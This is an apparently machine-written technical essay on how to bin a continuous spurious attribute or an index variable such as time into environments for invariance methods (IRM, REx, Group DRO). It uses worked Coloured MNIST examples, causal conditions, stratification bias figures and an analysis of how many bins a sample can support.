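# Cutting a continuous spurious attribute into discrete environments for invariance-based learning

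## Why invariance methods need groups, and the ways of making them

Invariance-based learning methods train predictors to keep working when the data change. Ordinary training picks up anything that correlates with the label in the training set, including some features that will mislead the model later. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs that mostly show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. A network can learn to classify the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. The landscape is a spurious attribute, a property of the input that predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label stays the same. Invariance methods tell the two apart by comparing groups of training examples, called environments (or "domains"), and keeping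 the features whose relation to the label is the same in every group.

Skin tone, age, brightness and time of day vary continuously, so someone has to divide them into groups before most of these methods can run.

### Coloured MNIST, with two colours and with many

The standard test case is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped that label at random in 25% of cases. A classifier that perfectly predicts the provisional label from the digit's shape is therefore right 75% of the time. They also tinted each image red or green. The colour agrees with the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% at test.

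Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method, which minimises average loss and ignores environments, reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, far below chance. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A model given only greyscale images reached 73.0% at test.

In an equal mix of the two training environments, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Nothing in the pooled data shows that colour is the wrong feature to use. The evidence against colour is that it agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, which only someone who knows which image came from which environment can see. For this reason, Arjovsky and colleagues object to the habit of shuffling datasets. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions,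 and shuffling them removed the information about what was stable across writers.

Suppose the images are no longer red or green but share a single tint, with intensity from 0 to 1, that tends to be darker for images with label 1. Intensity doesn't sort the images into two groups as red and green did, because hardly any two images have exactly the same shade. Suppose also that the link between tint and label weakens smoothly over a year of data collection instead of jumping between two batches. The two environments then disappear as well, because every image has its own date and its own strength of link. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the limiting case, in which each example is its own environment.

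### The invariance condition

Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label, $E$ for the environment and $\Phi(X)$ for the features that a model extracts from the input. The invariance condition is

$$P(Y \mid \Phi(X), E = e) = P(Y \mid \Phi(X)) \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The invariance condition requires that, given the learned features, the environment provides no further information about the label. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states the condition in this form and notes that it covers regression as well as classification. Arjovsky and colleagues use a slightly weaker version, in which only the expected label has to match across environments, and only at feature values that occur in both. When the label has two values, its expectation determines its whole distribution, so the versions differ only in the restriction to shared feature values, which causes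 problems discussed below.

In Coloured MNIST, shape satisfies the invariance condition because it agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training environments, while colour violates it. But a feature that takes the same value for every image also satisfies the condition, because about half the images in each environment carry label 1. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that the condition must be paired with a requirement for accuracy, because a learner could otherwise meet it by discarding the input.

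### Four objectives

The main methods combine the two demands in different ways. Let $R^e$ be the average loss, or risk, in environment $e$.

IRM splits the model into features $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that sits on top of them:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

The sum is the demand for accuracy. The constraint requires one and the same $w$ to be the best possible classifier in every environment, where $\bar w$ stands for any rival classifier. That makes a hard problem, with one optimisation nested inside another for each environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues also give a practical version, IRMv1:

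$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If changing $w$ slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the prediction was not optimal there, and the squared gradient measures how far off it was. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. Suppose a model uses only colour and has learned from the pooled data to be 85% confident. It is underconfident in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and overconfident in the one where it is right 80% of the time, so it is penalised in both.

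Restricting IRM to a scalar classifier, as IRMv1 does, can change which predictor it selects. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows this on a version of Coloured MNIST reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one example, the shape bit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training environments, while the colour bit disagrees 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. When IRMv1 fails on binned data, the cause may therefore be this restriction rather than the bins.

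Risk extrapolation (REx) compares the losses directly. Its usual form, V-REx, comes from Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\theta).$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, $m$ for the number of environments and $\beta$ for the weight on the variance of the risks. With $\beta = 0$ the objective is just the sum of the losses, which is ERM when the environments are equally large. Predicting from colour gives error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments, and predicting from shape gives 25% in both, so a large enough $\beta$ favours shape even though shape makes more mistakes in training. The variance cannot distinguish a poorly fitted environment from a noisy one, and V-REx did badly in simulations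 where the noise differed between environments. This matters for binning by age, because equal loss across age bins is the wrong target if a diagnosis is harder to make in old patients.

V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy on Coloured MNIST with the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM. Neither that figure nor IRM's 66.9% is a safe guide to performance in practice. When Krueger and colleagues used the DomainBed benchmark suite and chose settings using only data from the training environments, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on the Coloured MNIST task.

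Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst-off group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g \in \{1, \dots, m\}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x, y))\big],$$

where $g$ runs over the $m$ groups, $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. There is no sum on the page, but the maximum equals the largest weighted sum $\sum_g q_g R^g(\theta)$ over all weights $q_g$ that are non-negative and add up to 1. So Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is. It does not protect against changes in what a group contains, as Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, stress. When the groups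 are bins of a continuous attribute, a shift from the pale end of a bin to its dark end is a change of exactly that kind.

Each of the four objectives uses a finite set of groups and needs a risk for each one. If every example is its own environment, there are as many groups as examples, and each risk is estimated from a single image, which isn't enough to tell whether colour agrees with the label 90% or 80% of the time.

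### Binning the attribute, or binning an index variable

Two different operations go by the name of binning, and mixing them up can defeat the method.

One way to make groups is to cut the spurious attribute itself, so that pale tints form one group and dark tints another. The other is to cut an index variable, a recorded quantity such as time or age along which the link between attribute and label changes. Images from January to June might form one group and images from July to December another, with every shade in both groups. The index variable need not be visible in the input. Lin and colleagues give the example of predicting processor load in a data centre, where the pattern changes with the time of day and the date. *TIF* (2025) builds on IRMv1 and concerns Android malware detectors, which lose accuracy as malware evolves. It requires any split to produce environments that expose the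 unstable information a learner should ignore.

The same quantity, such as time of day, can be either a spurious attribute or an index variable. It is a spurious attribute when the label can be predicted from the light in a photograph, and an index variable when it is only the timestamp on a server log.

Two-colour Coloured MNIST is small enough that we can work out what each grouping does. The table gives the accuracy of a colour-only classifier and a shape-only classifier in each group, assuming training environments of equal size.

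| Grouping of the training images | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| By training environment | 90%, 80% | 75%, 75% |
| By colour (red, green) | 85%, 85% | 75%, 75% |
| By colour and label (four groups) | 100% in the two groups where colour and label agree, 0% in the other two | 75% in all four |

Grouping by environment corresponds to binning an index variable. It suits IRM and REx, which respond to the difference between colour's 90% accuracy in one environment and 80% in the other. It doesn't help Group DRO, because colour's 80% in the worse environment is still higher than the 75% from shape, so relying on colour gives the best worst-group accuracy. Krueger and colleagues ran this comparison, and Group DRO scored 88.9% in training and 22.3% at test.

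Grouping by colour alone helps none of the methods. The variance of the risks is zero for both classifiers, so REx selects the more accurate one, which uses colour. Colour also satisfies IRM's condition by default, because no colour occurs in both groups. Shape fails the condition, because among the digits 5 to 9, about 94% of the red images have label 1, compared with about 35% of the green ones. Using bins of an attribute as environments for IRM therefore risks penalising the feature one wants to keep.

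Group DRO works with the four groups by colour and label because colour always predicts the wrong label in two of them. Crossing attribute with label is the usual practice. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each pair of attribute value and label, which gives $|\mathcal{A}| \times |\mathcal{Y}|$ groups for $|\mathcal{A}|$ attribute values and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the CelebA set of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute, the smallest of the four groups has 1,387 of 162,770 images. A continuous attribute must first be binned, so ten age bands and two labels make twenty groups. These crossed groups are not useful as environments for IRM, because each contains only one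 label and knowing the group therefore reveals the label.

If the label is continuous too, it also has to be cut into bins. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, study tasks such as predicting a person's age from a photograph when ethnicity is the spurious attribute. They form a group from each combination of target bin and attribute value, but insist that these groups are auxiliary and not part of the task itself. One of their experiments supports this caution. When the label was digit identity and the attribute was background colour, errors outside a colour's usual classes were nearly all-or-nothing. When the label was instead the angle of a rotated digit, the error grew gradually with distance from the colour's usual angles, so the model's behaviour did not change abruptly at the edge between two bins.

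### Where the cut points come from

Dividing a variable into $k$ bins takes $k - 1$ cut points. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2025) defines each bin as the values above one cut point, up to and including the next. Binning strategies differ in how they place the cut points, and the placement affects which dependence a learner can detect.

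The simplest strategy is a single threshold, which makes two groups. Studies of skin tone often measure lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and separate darker from lighter skin at 60. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) uses this split as a baseline.

Equal-width binning divides the range into intervals of the same length, however many examples fall in each. Five bins on the lightness scale would have cut points at 20, 40, 60 and 80.

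Equal-count binning, also called quantile or equal-frequency binning, puts the same number of examples in each bin and lets the bin widths vary. Asudeh and colleagues give the example of sixteen people sorted by income, who are split into four bins by cutting after the fourth, eighth and twelfth person. People with identical incomes must stay in the same bin, so with many ties the counts are only roughly equal.

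Conventional units, such as decades of age, take their cut points from outside the dataset. For skin tone, there is the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and the newer Monk scale, which has ten. Sometimes an author creates a convention for the purpose. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) divides ages 17 to 80 into six career stages, beginning with "Youth" at 17 to 25. The stated reasons are that broad bands keep enough people in each group and that the effect of age on decisions tends to follow stages of life.

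Bins can also be fitted to the outcome. Shilova and colleagues choose the bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ of an attribute $A$ that maximise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(A \in B_k)\,\big(P(Y = 1 \mid A \in B_k) - P(Y = 1)\big)^2.$$

Each term is the squared distance between a bin's rate of positive outcomes and the overall rate, weighted by the bin's share of the population so that a tiny extreme bin does not dominate. $Y$ may be the true label or a model's prediction. Their algorithm, FairGroups, lays a fine equal-width grid over the attribute and tries every way of joining neighbouring cells into $K$ bins. In one synthetic example, the rate of positive outcomes jumps at 20, 30, 55 and 88 on a scale of 100, so the cuts should fall there. A faster variant clusters the cells by their outcome rates, but it can group distant stretches of the scale together unless the rate only rises or only falls along it.

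Asudeh and colleagues instead fit their bins to the demographic make-up of the data. Their data has sixteen people, eight from each of two groups. Equal-count binning puts three people from one group and one from the other in the lowest income bin. Cuts after the sixth, eighth and twelfth person give bins of unequal size, each with equal numbers from both groups.

Soft groups need no cut points. Creager and colleagues learn a probability $q_i(e)$ that each example $i$ belongs to environment $e$. They take a fixed reference model, usually trained by ERM, and choose the $q_i(e)$ to maximize the IRMv1 gradient penalty, which measures how badly the model violates the invariance condition. They then train a new model on the resulting environments. If the reference model relies on colour in Coloured MNIST, the split that maximizes the penalty puts the images whose colour agrees with their label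 in one environment and the rest in the other. This method works without measuring or naming the attribute, but the quality of the split depends on how informative the reference model's mistakes are.

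## What cut points reveal or hide when data are unlimited

Bins with few images give noisy estimates, and that noise alone can make a grouping fail. With unlimited images the noise disappears, and any remaining problem comes from the placement of the cut points.

### A label, a shape and a shade

The following example replaces the red and green in Coloured MNIST with a continuous tint. Its numbers follow from the definitions below, not from a published experiment.

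The label $Y$ is a fair coin, 0 or 1. The digit's shape $S$, also 0 or 1, agrees with the label 75% of the time. The colour intensity $a$ runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) and has density

$$p(a \mid Y = 1) = 2a, \qquad p(a \mid Y = 0) = 2(1 - a).$$

Given the label, intensity is independent of shape. The two densities average to 1 everywhere, so all intensities are equally common, and Bayes' rule gives $P(Y = 1 \mid a) = a$. For example, an image of intensity 0.8 has label 1 with probability 80%.

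A classifier that uses only colour predicts label 1 when the intensity is above 0.5 and is right 75% of the time, the same as one that uses only shape. A classifier that uses both is right 81% of the time. It relies on shape when the intensity is between 0.25 and 0.75, and on colour outside that range. If the link between colour and label reversed at test time, its accuracy would drop to 44%, while shape alone would still give 75%, so shape is the feature to keep.

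Now cut the intensity at 0.5 and treat the two bins as environments. Three quarters of the images with label 1 are bright, compared with one quarter of those with label 0. For an image with shape 1, the odds of label 1 are 3 to 1 before anyone looks at the bin. The bright bin multiplies those odds by 3 and the dark bin divides them by 3, so

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = 1, \text{bright}) = 0.9, \qquad P(Y = 1 \mid S = 1, \text{dark}) = 0.5.$$

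The invariance condition requires these two numbers to be equal, so shape fails it. Colour satisfies it, because the bin adds no information once the exact intensity is known, and the probability is $a$ in either case. A learner that enforced the condition would therefore discard shape and keep colour.

Shape fails the invariance test wherever the cut falls. With a cut at $c$, the bright bin multiplies the odds by $(1 + c)/(1 - c)$, which is always above 1, and the dark bin multiplies them by $c/(2 - c)$, which is always below 1.

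### Binning an effect of the label

The label affects the colour, and the bin is computed from the colour, so the bin carries information about the label that shape lacks. An invariance test therefore rejects shape, even though it is the right feature. The same test accepts the exact colour, which is the wrong feature, because the bin adds no information about the label once the exact colour is known.

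The rule for avoiding this comes from invariant causal prediction, the statistical method that inspired IRM. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) tests every subset of the input variables for invariance across environments and reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the environments are legitimate, the probability of reporting any variable that is not a cause of the label is at most $\alpha$, the error level chosen for the tests.

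Peters and colleagues also consider splitting a single dataset into artificial environments. The guarantee still holds if the splitting variable $U$ is not a descendant of the label, meaning that the label does not influence $U$ directly or through other variables. Any variable whose value is settled before the label meets this condition. Any function of $U$ also works, so the cut points can go anywhere. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, extends the condition to environments estimated from data, for example by clustering. The partition must not involve descendants of the response, which here is the label. His standard example of a safe partition is blocks of consecutive time.

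Running the procedure on the colour bins shows what happens when the condition fails. Of the four subsets to test, the empty set fails because 75% of bright images and 25% of dark ones have label 1. Shape alone also fails, as above. Colour passes, both alone and together with shape. Colour is the only variable common to the two passing subsets, so with unlimited data the method always identifies it as the cause of the label.

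Whether an attribute is a descendant of the label depends on the direction of influence in the particular dataset. In Coloured MNIST, colour is a descendant because the experimenters chose it based on the label. A patient's age is not a descendant of a diagnosis, because disease doesn't affect when someone was born, so bins of age are safe in this respect. But if age itself affects the risk of disease, only feature sets that include age can satisfy the invariance condition.

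Hidden common causes complicate this further, and Peters and colleagues mostly assume that none affect the label. Suppose that patients with darker skin have less access to care and reach a clinic with more advanced disease. Skin tone is not an effect of the diagnosis, but a skin-tone bin can still carry information about the diagnosis that lesion shape lacks. Lesion shape can then fail the condition.

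### The same bins under different objectives

The practical objectives do not all enforce the full invariance condition, so they respond differently to the same cut. The table gives the accuracy of the two single-feature classifiers under several groupings of the example.

| Grouping by colour intensity | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Two bins, cut at 0.5 | 75%, 75% | 75%, 75% |
| Two bins, cut at 0.4 | 80%, 72% | 75%, 75% |
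| Three equal bins | 83%, 58%, 83% | 75%, 75%, 75% |
| Two bins cut at 0.5, crossed with label | 100% in two groups, 0% in two | 75% in all four |

IRMv1 gives both features a penalty of zero in every row without labels. The penalty is positive only if rescaling the classifier's log-odds would lower the loss in some bin. A shape classifier has 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time in each bin, so rescaling would not lower the loss. But in the bright bin, it gives label 1 a probability of 0.75 for images with shape 1 and 0.25 for images with shape 0, when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. Both predictions are too low, and multiplying the log-odds can only move them in opposite directions. Adding an offset to the log-odds would reveal the error, because the gradient with respect to the offset is −0.19 in the bright bin and +0.19 in the dark one. Shape's penalty is therefore zero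 only because of the scalar restriction discussed earlier, whereas colour's would be zero even with an offset.

Since these classifiers all have zero penalty, IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest loss, which uses both features. Its penalty is zero because a classifier that already uses the exact colour cannot improve by learning the bin. IRMv1 therefore returns the ERM solution for any weight $\lambda$, and accuracy falls to 44% if colour reverses. Group DRO on the bins alone returns the same solution, because the best classifier overall is also the best inside each bin, including the worst one.

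Whether REx penalises colour depends on the number of bins. With two bins cut at 0.5, colour has the same risk in both, so REx does not penalise it. With three bins, colour is nearly useless in the middle and good at the ends. Its average log losses are 0.41, 0.67 and 0.41, while shape's is 0.56 in every bin. If only these two classifiers are compared, REx favours shape when $\beta$ is above about 12. Colour's accuracy falls and then rises along the scale, but two symmetric bins hide this because both have the same average. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, a letter about medical statistics, notes that many statisticians prefer three or more groups to a split at the median because three can reveal a non-linear trend.

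REx succeeds here partly by luck. It penalises colour because intermediate tints are ambiguous, regardless of whether the link between colour and label is stable. A flexible model can also avoid the penalty by using colour a little in every bin, just enough to keep the three losses equal.

When the bins are crossed with the label, Group DRO penalises the colour rule, as it did with two colours. Thresholding colour at 0.5 gives a worst-group accuracy of 0%, compared with 75% for shape. So when the attribute is an effect of the label, it is reasonable to use bins to form crossed groups for a worst-group objective, but not to form environments for IRM.

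### Cancellation when binning time

Binning an index variable such as time avoids the problem of descendants, but it has a problem of its own. Return to two colours, and let the rate at which colour agrees with the label drift in a cycle of length $T$:

$$\text{agreement at time } t = 0.8 + 0.1 \sin(2\pi t / T).$$

Shape agrees 75% of the time throughout. The label does not influence the date, so shape satisfies the invariance condition in any set of time bins. Whether colour visibly violates it depends on the cuts. In a bin of width $w$ centred on time $c$, colour's average agreement is

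$$0.8 + 0.1 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi w / T)}{\pi w / T} \cdot \sin(2\pi c / T).$$

The fraction in the middle is the share of the swing that remains after averaging. Two bins of half a cycle, starting at time 0, give 0.864 and 0.736. This gap is smaller than the true range of 0.7 to 0.9, but large enough for IRMv1 and REx to use. Bins of a whole cycle all average exactly 0.8, which hides the drift completely. If the cycle is a day, for example, binning by calendar date hides any difference between morning and evening.

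The placement of bins matters as well as their width. If the half-cycle bins start a quarter of a cycle later, each runs from a peak to a trough or back, and both average 0.8, so they reveal nothing even though their number and width are unchanged. Three bins per cycle are safer because no starting point makes all three averages equal. Starting at time 0, the averages are 0.872, 0.800 and 0.728.

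When the bins hide the drift, colour violates the invariance condition with respect to time but satisfies it with respect to the bins. The invariance condition is a statement that two variables are independent given a third. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of tests for such statements, explains that after discretisation the test concerns a different null hypothesis from the one about the continuous variables.

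When all environments are alike, the result depends on the learner. In invariant causal prediction, the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test, so the method reports no causes. Peters and colleagues describe merging environments as a trade between statistical power and the number of causes the method can identify, with the error guarantee intact. Bühlmann gives an example of a very coarse grouping from yeast genetics, with 160 measurements of ordinary yeast in one environment and 1,479 measurements of strains that each lacked a single gene in the other. Among 6,170 genes the method found only eight causal links, six of which matched strong effects in held-out experiments. IRM and REx always return a predictor, so with identical environments they select the more accurate feature, which is colour, at 80% accuracy.

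### How many distinct environments identification needs

In the drifting example, two bins with different agreement rates are enough because the data have only one spurious feature. With several spurious features, a learner can combine those whose individual drifts cancel.

Suppose two numbers, hue and brightness, describe the colour, and the label is −1 or +1. Each number is the label times a mean, plus noise of variance 1. The means for hue and brightness are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each feature's relationship to the label changes between environments, but their sum has mean 3 in both, so it predicts the label identically and passes the invariance condition. In a third environment with means 1 and 1, the sum has mean 2, so it no longer passes, and no other nonzero weighting of hue and brightness passes across all three environments.

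Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general version. In their model, invariant and spurious features are Gaussian given the label, the input is a linear mixture of them, and each environment supplies unlimited data. With $E$ environments and $d_e$ spurious dimensions, solving IRM exactly gives the classifier built on all the invariant features and nothing else, provided that

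$$E > d_e.$$

With fewer environments and linearly independent means, a combination like the sum above always exists. It satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the invariant classifier, so IRM selects it. Sometimes even a classifier that uses only spurious features has a lower loss than the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues compare their threshold with that of Arjovsky and colleagues, which in the most favourable case requires more than $d_e + d_e/d_c$ environments, where $d_c$ is the number of invariant dimensions. With ten spurious and five invariant dimensions, the older result requires more than twelve environments and the newer one more than ten.

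A continuous index such as the year can be cut into any number of bins, but the theorem also requires the environments to differ in sufficiently varied ways, and bins along a smooth drift may not. For example, if the means for hue and brightness move in a straight line from (2, 1) in January to (1, 2) in December, the year contains only two distinct environments for this purpose, however finely it is cut. The sum of the means stays at 3 all year, so the sum passes in all twelve monthly bins and all 365 daily bins.

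The linear setting is also the more favourable one. When the input is a non-linear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the invariant one on almost all the training data but behaves like ERM in environments far enough from those in training. Its penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions, so it looks like a good solution. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough in the new environment, its error rate is about 97.5% or higher. They derive corresponding failures for the alternatives to IRM, including the variance penalty in REx. Avoiding these failures would require training environments that roughly cover the possible ones, and they argue that ERM could then be expected to do just as well. Binning cannot add that coverage if the data lack it. For example, if colour agreed with the label between 70% and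 90% of the time all year, no way of cutting up the year produces a bin in which it agrees 10% of the time.

Other objectives need a similar number of environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proves that MRI-v1, an alternative to IRMv1, removes every spurious dimension from a linear predictor when the environments outnumber those dimensions and are in general position. Unlike the corresponding proof for IRMv1, this one does not assume Gaussian noise.

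In two small examples, a third environment shows which features are invariant by changing something that the first two had in common. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, compute the probability that each subset of features is the invariant one. In their first example, $x_1$ is a cause of the outcome and $x_2$ an effect. The distribution of $x_1$ differs between the first two environments, but $x_2$ depends on the outcome in the same way in both. Two subsets are then invariant, $x_1$ alone and the pair, and the probability is split between them. In a third environment $x_2$ also depends on $x_1$, and the probability concentrates on $x_1$. In the other example both features are causes, but $x_2$ has the same distribution in the first two environments, so $x_1$ alone wrongly appears invariant. The third environment shifts the mean of $x_2$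 from 0.5 to −0.5, and only the pair is still invariant. In either example, a third bin that repeated an earlier contrast would have left the ambiguity in place.

More variation between environments can lead IRM to discard a useful feature. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) considers an outcome equal to $x_1 + c\,x_2$ plus noise, where $c$ is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. Only $x_1$ is invariant across all environments, so IRM discards $x_2$ even though it is a cause of the outcome. Separating the environments by the sign of $c$ and running IRM within each set makes $x_2$ count as invariant and improves predictions, while an effect of the outcome still fails the invariance test. The grouping thus determines which features look stable. Cancellation can also make $x_2$ look irrelevant, because a time bin that covers equal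 stretches of $c = +1$ and $c = -1$ gives it an average coefficient of zero. The paper relies on outside knowledge to choose the partition, because the computation needed to search for it without that knowledge grows exponentially with the number of environments.

### Dependence left inside the bins

Cut points also discard variation within each bin. In the colour-intensity example, the environments could be three equal bins and the model could use only a coarse feature, bright or dark. Among dark images, label 1 has probability 1/6 in the lowest third of the scale and 5/12 in the part of the middle third below 0.5, so the coarse feature fails the invariance condition, although the exact intensity passes it. Statisticians meet the same difficulty when they test for independence. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) represents the discretised variable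 in a causal graph as a separate variable derived from the continuous one. Holding the derived variable fixed leaves the original free to vary. In *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn that applying tests directly to discretised data can lead to incorrect conclusions.

The size of the leftover has a classic estimate from medical statistics. To compare groups of people who differ in age, one can sort everyone into age bands, or strata, compare within each band and average the results. Rubin and Rosenbaum (2012), in *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score*, recall that William Cochran used this method in 1968 to compare the death rates of cigarette smokers, cigar and pipe smokers, and non-smokers. Cochran also calculated how much of the bias from a continuous variable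 such as age the method removes. For a small difference between the groups, the share is approximately

$$1 - \frac{\text{average variance of the variable within a stratum}}{\text{its total variance}}.$$

The table lists his figures next to the same quantity for the colour example. In that example, the quantity is the share of the difference in average intensity between the two labels that disappears when the labels are compared within bins.

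| Number of bins | Cochran (1968), normal variable | Colour-intensity example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 67% |
| 3 | 79% | 83% |
| 4 | 86% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 93% |
| 6 | 92% | 95% |

The first few cuts remove most of the bias. Five strata became customary, and Akers (2010), in *Determination of the Optimal Number of Strata for Bias Reduction*, suggests that researchers mostly kept to that number for convenience and comparability. In simulations with 3 to 20 strata, Akers found that using more than five reduced bias further, especially in large samples. With only five strata, the last 10% of the bias remains even when data are unlimited, because a larger sample only measures it more precisely.

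Cochran calculated his percentages assuming that the variable is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, that the groups' means are not far apart, that the strata contain equal numbers of people, and that the outcome changes linearly with the variable. If the attribute is skewed, or the outcome jumps within a stratum, much more bias can remain after stratification.

The linearity assumption is the hardest to carry over to neural networks, because a network can learn a separate colour threshold in each bin. In the colour example with two bins crossed with the label, a classifier that ignores shape and predicts label 1 for intensities between 0.29 and 0.5 and above 0.71 is right 66% of the time in all four groups. With four bins, which remove 90% of the difference in means, a similar colour-only rule is still right at least 57% of the time in every group. Shape alone is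 right 75% of the time, but a flexible model can combine shape and colour, and the Group DRO optimum under log loss does so. The exact shade within a bin still helps to predict the label, whatever weights the objective places on the groups.

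## How many bins a sample can support

With a finite sample, each bin's average loss is an estimate, and finer bins give noisier estimates. REx penalises the variance of these averages across bins, and noise raises that variance just as a real difference between bins would. With too many bins, noise alone can give a feature a large penalty.

### Proposition 1 of *Continuous Invariance Learning*

Lin and colleagues study this in a simple setting. The input has one spurious feature, say colour, and one invariant feature, say shape, and the learner only chooses which to use. The $n$ examples fall equally into $K$ bins of $b = n/K$ each. Colour's true loss varies between bins, following a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, while shape's true loss is the same in every bin. Within a bin, a feature's loss on a single example varies around its true loss with variance $\sigma^2$. The values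 of $\sigma$ for colour and shape are drawn independently from the same exponential distribution.

In each bin, the observed average loss misses the true one by an error with variance $\sigma^2/b$. Squaring these errors and adding them over the bins gives the noise in the penalty, which the proof sketch compares with the signal from colour's real variation:

$$\text{noise} = K \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{b} = \frac{K^2\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{signal} = K\tau^2.$$

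The noise grows quadratically with the number of bins $K$, but the signal grows only linearly. If the number of examples per bin goes to infinity, the proposition guarantees that shape has the lower expected REx loss with probability approaching 1. But once $K$ exceeds a constant times $\tau\sqrt{n}$, colour has the lower expected loss with probability at least 1/4.

The probability of 1/4 is over the draws of the two $\sigma$ values, not over the sampling of the data. More bins can reverse the order only if shape's losses are noisier than colour's, which happens in half of the draws. Requiring shape's losses to be noisier by a fixed margin reduces the probability to 1/4. In a real dataset the two noise levels are fixed, so the proposition shows that REx can fail but not how often it fails in practice.

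The $\sqrt{n}$ threshold doesn't follow from the proof sketch. Setting noise equal to signal in the sketch gives $K = n\tau^2/\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $n$ and so fixes the number of examples per bin. The appendix instead writes the leading noise term as $K^2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, using a standard deviation where the sketch uses a variance. An error with variance $\sigma^2/b$ has an expected square of $\sigma^2/b$, so the sketch is correct. The later version, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, keeps both the threshold and the mismatch. Too many bins can still mislead REx, but the problem begins at a much larger number of bins than $\sqrt{n}$.

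### The numbers for Coloured MNIST

Coloured MNIST shows how much larger. Take 50,000 images, half from each training environment, and cut each environment into equal bins. Count a wrong prediction as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. For a fixed classifier, the expected variance of the observed losses across bins is

$$V + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{s^2}{b},$$

where $V$ is the true variance between bins and $s^2$ is the average variance of individual losses within a bin. Colour is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other, so $V = 0.05^2 = 0.0025$. An error rate $p$ gives individual losses a variance of $p(1-p)$, so $s^2$ is 0.125 for colour, the average of 0.09 and 0.16. Shape is wrong 25% of the time everywhere, so $V = 0$ and $s^2 = 0.1875$.

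| Bins | Images per bin | Colour's expected penalty | Shape's expected penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.0025 | 0.000004 | 667 |
| 16 | 3,125 | 0.0025 | 0.00006 | 45 |
| 224 | 223 | 0.0031 | 0.0008 | 3.7 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 0.0051 | 0.0038 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.1275 | 0.1875 | 0.7 |

At 224 bins, which is about $\sqrt{n}$, colour's penalty is 3.7 times as large as shape's. Above 2,000 bins, or below about 25 images per bin, shape's penalty is larger. With one image per bin, the penalty is the variance of the loss over the whole dataset, so shuffling the environment labels would not change it.

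Shape is noisier here because it makes more mistakes, and $p(1-p)$ rises until the error rate reaches 50%. People use invariance methods when the spurious feature is more accurate in training than the invariant one. With this loss, the invariant feature is then noisier, so the reversal is more likely than independent draws of $\sigma$ would suggest.

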